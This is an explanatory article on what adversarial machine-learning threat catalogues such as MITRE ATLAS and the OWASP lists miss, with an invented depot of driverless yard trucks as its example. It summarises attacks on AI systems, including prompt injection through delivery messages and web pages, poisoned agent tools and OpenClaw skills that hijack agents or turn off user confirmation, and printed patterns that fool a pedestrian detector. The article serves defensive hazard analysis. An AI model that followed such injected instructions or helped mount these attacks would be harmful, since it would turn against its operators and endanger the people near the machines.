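# Hazards that adversarial machine-learning threat catalogues miss

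## Threat catalogues and hazard identification

A threat catalogue is a published, structured list of ways to attack machine-learning systems, often with case studies and mitigations. The best known is ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, which the non-profit MITRE Corporation began in 2020. Security teams use these lists to plan tests and defences. Safety engineers use them for hazard identification, which means working out, before a system enters service, how it could injure someone, damage property or expose private data. The lists include attacks that an engineer would be unlikely to think of alone, but they omit much of what can go wrong with a machine that contains a model.

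Four basic attacks recur in nearly every catalogue. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong output. Law notes in a University of South Australia glossary that adversaries usually make one by subtly modifying a legitimate sample. Poisoning is tampering with a model's training data or weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Model extraction is copying a model by querying it many times and training a second model on the answers. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator did not intend it to follow.

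### Inside an ATLAS entry

ATLAS has four main kinds of record. A tactic is an adversary's goal at some stage of an attack, such as getting into the system. A technique describes how an adversary pursues such a goal. A mitigation is a defence, with links to the techniques it works against. A case study describes one real incident or one research or red-team exercise (a red team attacks a system with its owner's consent).

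In MITRE's *Evade AI Model* technique (AML.T0015), for example, an adversary either crafts data whose contents the model cannot correctly identify or generates a deepfake for a model that expects authentic data. Its examples come from ordinary security work, such as malware that evades an AI-based scanner or a fake face that gets an intruder through a biometric login.

The July 2026 data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) links this technique to three tactics. The fake face at the login serves Initial Access, and the disguised malware serves Defense Evasion. The third tactic is Impact, where the wrong output is itself the adversary's goal. Impact is the link that matters for anyone who works on physical machinery, because when a vehicle's detector misses a person, that failure is already the damage an attacker could want.

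The mitigations include deepfake detection (AML.M0034) and a programme of practice attacks (AML.M0035). In the programme, the owner runs representative digital, multimodal and physical evasion attacks against the system and uses the successful ones to improve the model, input checks, human oversight and monitoring. Neither description includes a figure for how much the measure reduces an attacker's chance of success, so a safety engineer who needs one has to obtain it by testing.

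A case study lists techniques in the order the attacker used them. In *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a red team with access to the target model and its data crafted evasive inputs offline. It then reached the production system through an exposed API, submitted the inputs to check that they worked, and replayed them in the live attack. ATLAS classifies this last step as Evade AI Model, under the tactic Impact. Other case studies record crimes, such as an attack on a facial-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of over $77 million (MITRE, 2023).

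MITRE's July 2026 ATLAS file contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, which are narrower forms of a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques for the September 2025 release, which also introduced a label for how much evidence supports each one. Secondary pages often give a larger number. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 170 techniques, a total that makes sense only if it includes sub-techniques. The July file would have 178 by that count. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports a separate machine count of techniques in the May data, also 101. MITRE now issues releases monthly, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), so anyone who cites a size should also cite the version.

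### The NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. It groups attacks by type, whereas ATLAS arranges them in sequence. It first separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Within each, it classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they occur, the attacker's goal (to break availability, corrupt outputs, extract private information or, for generative systems, enable misuse) and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. An attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and black-box if the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. NIST intends the taxonomy to provide a common language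 for later standards and practice guides, so it helps engineers name an attack precisely but is less useful for finding out whether anyone has ever carried it out.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, ranks risks in lists of ten. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released its latest list for language-model applications in August 2026, based it on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion, and mapped it to ATLAS and NIST. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the categories: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (more tools or permissions than the task needs), supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption of computing resources, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the vector stores from which a model retrieves text, and improper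 output handling. A companion list from December 2025 covers agents, AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions through tools. Its entries include goal hijacking, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and the exploitation of people's trust in an agent. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces several of the list's entries for financial firms. These lists reach a little beyond attacks, because a language model can produce misinformation without an adversary. But they cover only applications that contain a language model, so they exclude a camera system that detects pedestrians.

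### A fleet of yard trucks

The discussion below uses a single invented example, and all its numbers are illustrative. A freight depot operates 50 driverless yard trucks, which move trailers between parking bays and loading docks at up to 15 km/h. Each truck finds its position by satellite and has a pedestrian detector, a model that combines camera images with lidar (laser distance measurement). When a truck stops for an obstruction, it stays there until a remote supervisor has checked the video and approved a restart. A language model acts as the dispatch assistant, reading delivery messages from haulage firms and assigning trailers to trucks. Every three months the operator retrains the detector on footage from the yard.

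Five ATLAS entries plainly apply.

| ATLAS technique | Tactics it serves | How it could happen at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Initial Access, Defense Evasion, Impact | A printed pattern on a jacket keeps the detector from registering the wearer |
| Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Persistence | Someone slips mislabelled footage into the next retraining round |
| Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | An intruder changes the weights in the file that all 50 trucks load |
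| AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Initial Access | The ready-made model on which the operator builds contains a hidden flaw that an attacker planted |
| LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Execution | A delivery message carries instructions, and the dispatch assistant follows them |

Every row deserves work. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model*, for instance, includes malware that runs when a computer loads the model, which an engineer who thought only about detection accuracy could easily overlook. Model extraction fits the depot less well because nobody outside can query the detector, though a thief who got hold of a truck's computer could. All five rows are about a model or its data. None covers the satellite receiver or the supervisor's decision to restart a truck.

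### Starting from the loss

In hazard identification, a loss is an outcome stakeholders will not accept, such as injury, property damage or disclosure of private data. A hazard is a system state that, together with certain surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. At the depot, "a truck is moving while a person is in its path" is a hazard. It leads to a loss if the person does not get clear in time, which depends partly on things the operator does not control. A loss scenario is a specific chain of causes that produces a hazard and then a loss.

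Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) comes from the car industry, where the international standard ISO 26262 prescribes it. Engineers list the vehicle's functions and ask how each could malfunction. The brakes, for example, might fail to act, act without being commanded, act too weakly or act too late. The engineers pair each malfunction with a driving situation to define a hazardous event. They then grade the event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure, or how often the situation arises (E0 to E4), and controllability, or how well the people involved could still avert harm (C0 to C3, where C3 is the least controllable). The three grades determine an integrity level, from A to D, which sets how rigorous the later engineering must be. When all three grades are above zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding their numbers: a sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives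 A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a yard truck fails to brake while reversing towards a dock where people work on foot. A fatal injury is likely (S3), people are there on most trips (E4), and someone between the truck and the dock can do little to avoid harm (C3), so the sum is 10 and the level is D. If the operator reorganised the docks so that people were seldom on foot there, exposure might drop to E2, the sum to 8 and the level to B. The engineers finish with a safety goal, for example that a truck must stop before it touches anyone in its path. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles in series production, and trucks that never leave a private yard probably fall under machinery rules, but the procedure can be used for them too. The engineers establish what would be intolerable before they look for causes, so they can complete the procedure without saying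 why the brakes failed.

HARA in this form begins with malfunctions. Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to examine how a system is controlled, on the premise that losses can occur even when every component works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and John Thomas (2018) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios.

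The control structure consists of loops in which a controller, which may be software or a person, issues control actions to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is its representation of the process's current state. The depot has at least two loops of interest. Driving software commands the brakes based on sensor data, and the supervisor approves restarts based on video. If the process model is wrong, a controller can follow its rules exactly and still cause an accident.

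A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst checks each action against all four.

| Way of being unsafe | Driving software: brake | Supervisor: approve a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Absent when needed | No braking with a person in the path | No approval for a truck that blocks the fire lane |
| Present when unsafe | Hard braking with another truck close behind | Approval while a person stands in the path |
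| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking begins too late to stop in time | Approval before the delayed video has caught up |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Brakes release before the person is clear | Does not apply, since approval is a single act |

In one cell, the supervisor gives approval while a person stands in the path. The video may have frozen on an image of an empty lane. The supervisor may have six stopped trucks waiting and glance at each for two seconds. The person may be crouching under the trailer, out of the camera's view. Or the detector may have missed the person, possibly because of a patterned jacket that an attacker designed, so the screen shows "clear". STPA yields all four scenarios from the single question of how the approval could come about, and only the last traces back to Evade AI Model.

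An engineer using a threat catalogue starts from an attacker's action and asks whether anyone could do it here and what would result. In hazard identification, the engineer starts from a loss and works backward through hazards and control actions to causes, of which an attacker is one. Starting from Evade AI Model, the engineer can use the catalogue to get as far as a missed pedestrian. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on the truck's speed, its stopping distance, the lidar's share in the decision and the supervisor's screen. A general catalogue can't contain these facts because they are specific to the depot.

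Working backward also has weaknesses. An analyst can find unsafe actions only for the controllers in the diagram, so if the diagram omits the guard who lets lorries in at the gate, the analyst will miss anything the guard might do wrong. And an analyst who has never heard of adversarial patterns may write "detector misses person" and blame bad weather. A catalogue is good at supplying causes the analyst doesn't know about.

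### Three kinds of gap

MITRE deliberately gave ATLAS an adversary-centred scope. It describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques, based on observed attacks and realistic red-team demonstrations, and lists threat assessment, red teaming and attack reporting among its uses. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks, and means the two to complement each other. In the July 2026 data, 14 of the 16 tactics refer to an ATT&CK counterpart; the exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the motive was that traditional security models did not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The restricted scope also makes ATLAS usable, because a red team can act out an entry that has an adversary, a goal and a method. ATLAS is therefore right to leave out hazards such as worn brakes,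 but a hazard analyst would be wrong to treat its list as complete.

Catalogues omit hazards for different reasons, and the reason determines the remedy. A scope gap is a hazard that the catalogue was never meant to include, like the frozen video. No later release of ATLAS will add it, so the operator has to find it by another method, such as STPA.

An evidence gap is a hazard missing from a catalogue because such attacks are seldom detected, disclosed or accepted as cases. For example, someone might tape a pattern to a depot wall that makes trucks brake at nothing. If the supervisor cleared each stop and logged it as a "sensor fault", no case study would follow. The OWASP rankings may reflect such a gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners again ranked prompt injection first in 2026, although relatively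 few incidents had been recorded. The low count could mean that practitioners overrate the risk or that victims rarely notice or report attacks. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement that expert judgement and incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency. Where the two disagree, engineers should be slow to treat a short list of cases as a sign of safety.

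Entry lag is the time between the first public description of an attack class and its appearance in a catalogue. During that time, the depot's engineers could read about the attack in a conference paper or a researcher's blog but not in the catalogue. Monthly releases shorten the wait between MITRE's decision to add an entry and its publication. They do less to shorten the time before that decision, when somebody has to notice the attack, propose an entry and show that the attack works.

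## Checking which attacks the case studies leave out

An attack on a model becomes an ATLAS case study only if someone notices it, recognises that it involved an AI component, and discloses it. Someone must then submit it to MITRE, and MITRE must accept it. Some kinds of attack get through these steps more often than others, so the mix of cases in the catalogue can differ greatly from the mix of attacks in the world.

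Even a large attack can go undetected for months. Ray, an open-source framework for running AI workloads on clusters of computers, does not require users to log in, and its default settings may expose a cluster to the internet. According to MITRE's *ShadowRay* case study, attackers exploited such clusters for at least seven months before researchers at the security firm Oligo found out. Stolen computing time tends to show up on a bill, but a patterned strip of tape on a wall at the depot would leave only a few unexplained stops in a truck's log.

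Whether an attack is recognised depends partly on how an incident is defined. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme for reporting AI security incidents, which they define as events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and lead to harm, for example to health, property, legal rights or critical infrastructure. A truck that brakes for a taped pattern and hurts nobody would not qualify. The operator could still enter the pattern in the scheme's separate record for vulnerabilities, but only if someone at the depot had worked out why the truck stopped.

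People who do recognise an attack often keep it to themselves. The Linux Foundation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, says organisations often investigate AI security incidents internally, so others never learn from them. Vendors may also decide there is nothing to fix. In the ATLAS case study *AIKatz*, Lumia Security showed that an attacker could extract login tokens from the memory of desktop chat applications and impersonate the user. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft judged that the attack did not bypass a security boundary. The finding became public because Lumia published it.

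Security firms have a commercial reason to publish their research and submit case studies, whereas a depot operator who sees a vehicle brake oddly has little to gain from writing it up. Trend Micro advertised the acceptance of its own research into ATLAS as "both rare and highly impactful", noting that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to the latest phase of work on the catalogue. Five are banks and several sell security products or services, but none is a carmaker or a haulage firm.

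### Two equally common attacks

Suppose attackers worldwide carry out 1,000 message injections and 1,000 pattern attacks in a year. Message injection means prompt injection, which attackers could use against the depot's dispatch assistant. In a pattern attack, they place a printed design where it causes a vehicle to brake for no reason or fail to detect a person. These counts and the rates below are invented for illustration.

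| Filter | Message injection: pass rate | Attacks left | Pattern attacks: pass rate | Attacks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Someone detects the attack | 40% | 400 | 20% | 200 |
| Someone recognises the part AI played | 90% | 360 | 25% | 50 |
| Someone discloses it | 50% | 180 | 20% | 10 |
| Someone submits it | 30% | 54 | 20% | 2 |
| MITRE accepts it | 50% | 27 | 50% | 1 |

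Each rate applies to the attacks left in the row above. The chance that an attack becomes a case study is therefore the product of the five rates, which is 2.7% for message injection and 0.1% for patterns. A reader who treated case counts as frequencies would conclude that injection was 27 times as common. This distortion comes from multiplying several moderate differences, since no single rate is more than 3.6 times as high for injection as for patterns. MITRE's selection does not contribute to it, because MITRE accepts half the submissions of each kind.

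The single case study of a pattern attack is also only an average. If each attack passes or fails independently, there is a 37% chance that the year's 1,000 pattern attacks produce no case study.

Nobody knows the real rates, but an engineer can judge which of the five filters are narrow for a particular attack. That is often enough to decide whether a low count means anything.

### Auditing the ATLAS evidence

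MITRE publishes ATLAS as a structured data file, so anyone can check what the entries are based on. Each case study is labelled Incident or Exercise, and nearly every Incident lists a reporter. Of the 65 case studies numbered AML.CS0003 to AML.CS0067 in MITRE's July 2026 file, 17 are incidents and 48, roughly three-quarters, are exercises, which are demonstrations by researchers or red teams.

The labels need checking against the descriptions. *ClearviewAI Misconfiguration* is an Incident, but it was security researchers who got into the facial-recognition company's code. *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill* is an Exercise, although 16 real users downloaded and ran the researcher's tampered add-on within eight hours. Some Incidents also have no victim. Check Point Research found malware containing a prompt injection aimed at language models that analyse malware, but the injection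 failed on the models the researchers tried. An intruder added destructive instructions to an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, but a syntax error kept them from running. The entry on ProKYC, a deepfake tool sold to criminals, describes how a buyer could use it. An analyst who wants evidence of successful attacks by real adversaries has to exclude at least these three and the Clearview case, which leaves at most 13.

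It also helps to sort the 17 incidents by what the attackers exploited:

| What the attackers exploited or did | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Exposed or stolen credentials, open or badly configured servers, tampered downloads | 8 |
| Deceived a check on a person's face or identity, or sold a tool for doing so | 3 |
| Tried to deceive a model that screens for malware or fake web pages | 2 |
| Used an AI service to direct malware | 2 |
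| Corrupted a chatbot (Microsoft's Tay) through its conversations | 1 |
| Queried a model (Anthropic's Claude) on a large scale to copy its abilities | 1 |

Even the deceptions were often crude. In one, a man wore the same wig in his selfie and in the photo on a forged driving licence, and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.

Who reported the incidents also matters, because people report what they are in a position to see. Organisations that ran or maintained the attacked system reported six of the 17 incidents (two by Microsoft and one each by PyTorch, ID.me, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic). Outside security firms reported another six. The other five include reports from Ukraine's computer emergency team and a Microsoft unit that investigates break-ins. All these reporters watch networks, cloud accounts, software repositories or online identity checks. None of the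 65 case studies describes an attack on a vehicle, a robot or an industrial machine. The closest is an exercise in which SafeBreach researchers used a poisoned calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant operate windows, boilers and lights in a connected home.

Growth in the catalogue can also mislead. According to MITRE, ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025; by July 2026 it had 68. This doesn't mean that attacks doubled. MITRE introduced a new submission workflow between those dates, and Cunningham and Dotter credit the corporate collaboration with more than 20 new case studies. Of the 35 additions, 27 are exercises, and 31 concern language models or agents built on them. The depot's engineers therefore have much more evidence about the dispatch assistant than they had a year ago, but hardly any more about the pedestrian detector.

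MITRE gives ATLAS techniques one of three maturity labels. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated if it has been effective in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The ATLAS website now has a filter for these labels, so readers may be tempted to look only at the Realized techniques.

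A label applies to a technique whatever the target, so a single fraud at a login page is enough to make the technique Realized, even for a reader who works on trucks. A technique and its sub-techniques can also have different labels. In the July file, Acquire Public AI Artifacts is Realized, but its sub-technique Datasets is only Demonstrated. An engineer should read the label on the narrowest entry that fits and then look up the case behind it. The labels are also subject to the same filters as the case studies. If victims never notice or report attacks that use a technique, it can stay at Demonstrated while criminals use it every week.

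For the patterned jacket at the depot, such an audit would find an exercise in which MITRE's own red team used physical countermeasures to deceive a commercial face-identification service. The exercise is evidence that someone can fool a working system by altering an object in front of its camera, but it doesn't show how often anyone tries this on vehicles.

### Incident collections outside ATLAS

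Researchers who searched for AI security incidents have also found few. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected incidents into a database of 32. Many of these stemmed from a failure to follow established security and privacy practices. The published accounts usually lacked crucial information about the company and the application, so it was often unclear how anyone could have avoided the incident.

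This agrees with the ATLAS file, where eight of 17 incidents began with stolen credentials, open servers or similar security failures. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because incidents generally had to be noticed and reported to enter either collection. A company can identify the use of a stolen password from its access logs, but it may never find out that someone caused its model to give slightly wrong answers. Neglected security practice is certainly a common cause of AI incidents, but it probably accounts for a larger share of reported incidents than of all incidents.

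A larger database does not necessarily solve the problem. Bieringer and colleagues compare nine collections, the largest of which, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has more than 16,600 entries. Most of the nine depend on media articles rather than reports from the organisations concerned, so they contain what journalists thought worth covering. Three accept submissions from registered users, and only one, the 32-incident database, draws on anonymous reports. Although the comparison table is current to July 2026, it lists 31 ATLAS case studies, fewer than half the number in MITRE's own file for that month, so an analyst should take counts from the original data.

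### Whether laboratory attacks crowd out real ones

Some security researchers make the opposite complaint, that the field pays too much attention to attacks that hardly anyone carries out. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers rely on simple tactics. (A gradient shows how each small change to an input would alter a model's output, which lets an attacker design a very efficient adversarial example.) They reviewed all 88 papers on machine-learning attacks or defences that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89% evaluated only neural networks, 63% were about computer vision, and 80% used standard benchmarks.

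Two of the case studies describe commercial systems, Facebook's spam defence and a security company's phishing-page detector. A spammer on Facebook cannot simply query one classifier and see its verdict, although most papers on evading spam detectors assume this is possible.

Their explanation is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that defenders spend money on the attacks that cost them most. They cite Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked of adversarial examples, "why prioritize this one?", and pointed out that many attacks that are more common already get past detection.

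*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) tests part of this complaint with a 43-question survey of practitioners who work directly with AI models or data. Between April and July 2023, 271 people took part, and 201 of them answered every question. For the six most studied attacks, the researchers asked how often real systems give outsiders the access each attack needs.

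The conditions for all six attacks existed somewhere in the sample, but published research often overstated what an attacker could do. Evasion that requires both sending inputs and having the model was possible for 4.1% of respondents' systems, and evasion that requires only sending inputs was possible for 34.6%. In eight of 11 papers on the second kind, the attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a number in that range, because most systems allowed either very few queries or an unlimited number. Thirteen of 16 papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, but fewer than 10.7% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it.

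Volunteers recruited through social media and professional networks may not be typical, and the figures measure access, not how often anyone attacks. Asking about access is still useful to a hazard analyst. At the depot, no outsider can query the detector over a network, but anyone who gets into the yard can walk in front of a camera and see whether the truck stops.

Both complaints can be true. The catalogue can over-represent laboratory work and under-represent real attacks because researchers' exercises pass the filters far more easily. The people who carry out an exercise know that it happened and usually want to publish it. Suppose that, alongside the 1,000 invented pattern attacks, researchers carry out 40 exercises of the same kind. They publish 36 and submit 18, and MITRE accepts nine. The catalogue then has nine exercises and one incident, so 90% of its pattern cases come from researchers,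 although exercises made up only 4% of what happened.

A stronger claim, which would conflict with this picture, is that sophisticated attacks on models are missing from the record because they are rare. Testing it requires data that doesn't depend on victims coming forward. Apruzzese and colleagues had such data because they could examine web pages that had confused a security company's phishing detector. They report a lack of evidence of adversarial examples. MITRE's case study of the same work uses the term more broadly and calls the pages adversarial examples, although the attackers had only altered brand logos by simple manual methods. Those pages got past the model that compares logos, but other parts of the system caught them.

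This is good evidence that phishing gangs keep their methods simple, but weaker evidence about a freight yard, where an attacker might be a dismissed employee with a grudge and no interest in cost per victim. The depot should test crude alterations, such as tape, costumes and reflective clothing, before paying anyone to compute an optimal pattern.

### Incident sharing and reporting duties

Several schemes aim to record more of the incidents that the case studies leave out. MITRE has announced an initiative for sharing information about AI incidents. Bieringer and colleagues say that their own scheme goes into more detail on a system's intended purpose, its supply chain and its existing security measures. It also allows anonymous reports, which removes one reason not to report an incident. ETSI, a European standards body, has chosen the scheme as the basis for a standard on exchanging such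 information.

On 4 August 2026, members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the draft principles include confidential reporting of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and governance that no single vendor can control. Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part, because "an agent that probes a boundary and fails never gets published". SAFE began as a proposal with an open call for contributions, so its announcement doesn't show that anyone has reported anything through it. Confidential reports may also help participants without becoming public case studies.

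Unlike a voluntary scheme, the law can require companies to disclose incidents. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. That duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but it does not cover the supplier of a pedestrian detector. Article 73 sets a reporting duty for high-risk systems. The EU has moved its high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Under both articles, providers report to authorities, who do not have to pass anything on to MITRE. Neither article requires providers to report near misses that fall short of a serious incident.

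All these measures act mainly on disclosure and submission. If they raised disclosure to 100% for both kinds of attack in the invented example, message injection would go from 27 cases to 54, and pattern attacks from one to five. But 950 of the 1,000 pattern attacks would still drop out before disclosure, because nobody had detected them or recognised what they were. Only operators can do much about that. At the depot, the supervisor could record what each truck stopped for and keep the video, and an engineer could review any spot where trucks repeatedly stop for no visible reason.

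### What an absent case study can support

The filters determine how much an analyst can infer from finding no case studies of an attack. If each attack has a probability *p* of becoming a case study, the chance that *N* independent attacks produce none is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which for small *p* falls below 5% once *N* exceeds about 3/*p*. In the invented example, *p* is 0.027 for message injection, so an analyst who found no cases for the year could be fairly confident that there had been fewer than about 110 attacks. For patterns, *p* is 0.001, so finding no cases is compatible with almost 3,000 attacks.

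In practice, *p* is a guess, and the limit changes in proportion to it. An analyst who claims that an attack is rare because ATLAS has no case of it must therefore show that people would have noticed, recognised, disclosed and submitted such attacks. That is plausible for the theft of cloud credentials, which security firms watch for and like to write about, but hard to argue for tape on a depot wall.

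Even a sound argument of this kind is only about how often attackers have used a method in the past. It does not show that the method would fail, which requires testing, or that nobody will try it at this site, which depends on who has access and what they want. For the patterned jacket, the depot's engineers could record that ATLAS has no vehicle case, that the operator would probably not have noticed an attempt, and that anyone in the yard can put a pattern in front of a camera. They would then keep the scenario in the analysis, mark its likelihood as unknown, and set its priority by how badly someone could be hurt if the truck failed to stop.

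## Estimating how far a catalogue lags behind new attacks

Even an attack that researchers publish at once takes time to reach a catalogue. This entry lag is the time between the attack's first public description and its first catalogue entry. Comparing the entry date with the date of the attack's first known real use helps to show whether the delay mattered. An earlier entry gave the catalogue's readers a warning, but if the entry came later, the first victims could not have learned of the attack from the catalogue.

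### Dating four attack classes

The ATLAS data file gives a creation date for every technique. The other two dates have to come from papers, case studies and public warnings, which often establish only the earliest or latest possible date.

| Attack class | First public description | First known real use | ATLAS entry | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs designed to waste a model's computing time | June 2020 | None recorded in ATLAS | 30 March 2026 | 5 years 9 months |
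| Poisoned agent tools | 1 April 2025 | Early February 2026 at the latest | 30 January 2026 | 10 months |
| Deepfake voices and video used for phishing | May 2025 at the latest | May 2025 at the latest | 22 April 2026 | At least 11 months |
| Poisoned add-ons for the OpenClaw agent | 26 January 2026 | Early February 2026 at the latest | 9 February 2026 at the latest | At most 2 weeks |

The June 2020 date comes from *Sponge Examples*, a paper MITRE cites in its entry on resource-intensive queries. The date for agent tools comes from PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS case studies. Researchers at Invariant Labs hid instructions in a tool's description, and agents that connected to the tool read them and changed their behaviour. In a real case on the same site, someone published a harmless email tool, waited until it had over 1,000 downloads a week, then released a version that secretly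 copied every message to the publisher. MITRE's deepfake entry cites a May 2025 FBI warning about faked voices of senior US officials.

The lag depends heavily on how narrowly the engineer defines the class of attack. A poisoned OpenClaw add-on is one kind of poisoned agent tool, so its lag can be counted as either two weeks or ten months. MITRE also added Cost Harvesting, a broad entry on driving up a victim's computing costs, in May 2021, only 11 months after *Sponge Examples*. For hazard identification, the most useful end date is when the catalogue added the first entry that would have led an engineer to ask the right question.

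Creation dates can also mislead. MITRE announced triggered prompt injection in its September 2025 release, but the current file dates the entry to 4 November. In this attack, an event in the victim's system sets off a planted instruction. Dozens of the oldest techniques share the date 13 May 2021, which is probably when MITRE set up the data. The table omits ordinary prompt injection because its first public description is hard to date. MITRE gives 25 October 2023 for both the direct form, which a user types, and the indirect form, which the model picks up from a web page or other source.

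### Growth and release dates

ATLAS had 30 techniques and 13 case studies in June 2021, according to MITRE (2021). It has since grown as follows.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| July 2026 | 101 | 77 | 68 |

MITRE added a net 65 techniques and sub-techniques in the first 51 months and 66 in the next ten. The recent growth was uneven. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for November 2025, 18 more than two months earlier, whereas the May and July 2026 releases both had 101.

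These additions are a poor measure of how fast new attacks appear. Some come from older security work. Malicious Link, for example, which MITRE added in January 2026, has a counterpart in ATT&CK. Others result from organised effort. Cunningham and Dotter say that Secure AI, a project MITRE runs with member companies, helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

MITRE's earlier list of updates gives a rough estimate of how much monthly releases shorten the wait between finishing an entry and publishing it. The list has 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, one to seven months apart. An entry is more likely to be finished during a long gap than a short one, so the mean wait is the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice their total, or about 2.1 months. With monthly releases, the mean wait is half a month.

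The change therefore shortens the lag by about 1.6 months on average, and somewhat more if several of the old updates added no new techniques. The October 2021 release, for example, still had 30 techniques, according to its release note (MITRE, 2021). The lag for poisoned agent tools was ten months, so most of it must have had other causes.

### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE has also created a faster route for urgent cases, the Rapid Response Report. The first, which MITRE (2026) dated 9 February, is about OpenClaw, an agent that can carry out tasks on a user's systems without continuous human oversight. It covers four cases:

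- On 25 January, a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. He could read credentials for connected services and, by typing requests into the chat, gain full control of the container in which the agent ran.
- On 26 January, researchers demonstrated a poisoned skill, an add-on that extends what the agent can do. They exploited weaknesses in the skill registry to make theirs look trustworthy, and it reached over 4,000 downloads within an hour, although ATLAS's case study counts only 16 real users who ran it in the first eight hours.
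- On 1 February, a researcher showed that one click on a link could change the agent's settings, turn off user confirmation and run commands on the host computer.
- On 3 February, the security firm HiddenLayer demonstrated a web page whose hidden text imitated OpenClaw's own control markers. The model ran a script that planted instructions in its future prompts, so an attacker could keep sending it commands.

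MITRE published its analysis 15 days after the first case and six days after the last, but working this quickly meant relying on thinner evidence. Researchers produced all four cases, yet MITRE uses the techniques that recur in them to prioritise "the most likely vulnerabilities" and treats maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood. The four demonstrations show which weaknesses researchers chose to examine, and criminals may prefer others. The report still refers to critical techniques that "adversaries rely on", and Sundar (2026) repeats the phrase when announcing the report in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*.

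The report also describes seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw, but says all the techniques were demonstrated or realized elsewhere. At least five in its table, including Modify AI Agent Configuration, were already in the September 2025 release. For three techniques, the mitigation column reads "Still Under Investigation". Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application has since been renamed Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application.

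The early report was still useful because criminals were active in the same weeks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed and that Koi Security documented 341 malicious skills. Following up a weak entry may waste a few hours of an engineer's time, but waiting may leave an agent exposed for months. It is therefore sensible to use a new entry immediately as a source of possible causes, but to wait for better evidence before using it to estimate likelihood or relying on its mitigations.

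Entries that take longer to appear aren't always better supported. MITRE added its entry on deepfake phishing at least 11 months after criminals began using the method. The entry cites several actual frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, but its maturity label in the July file is Feasible, the lowest of the three.

### Two comparisons with other sources

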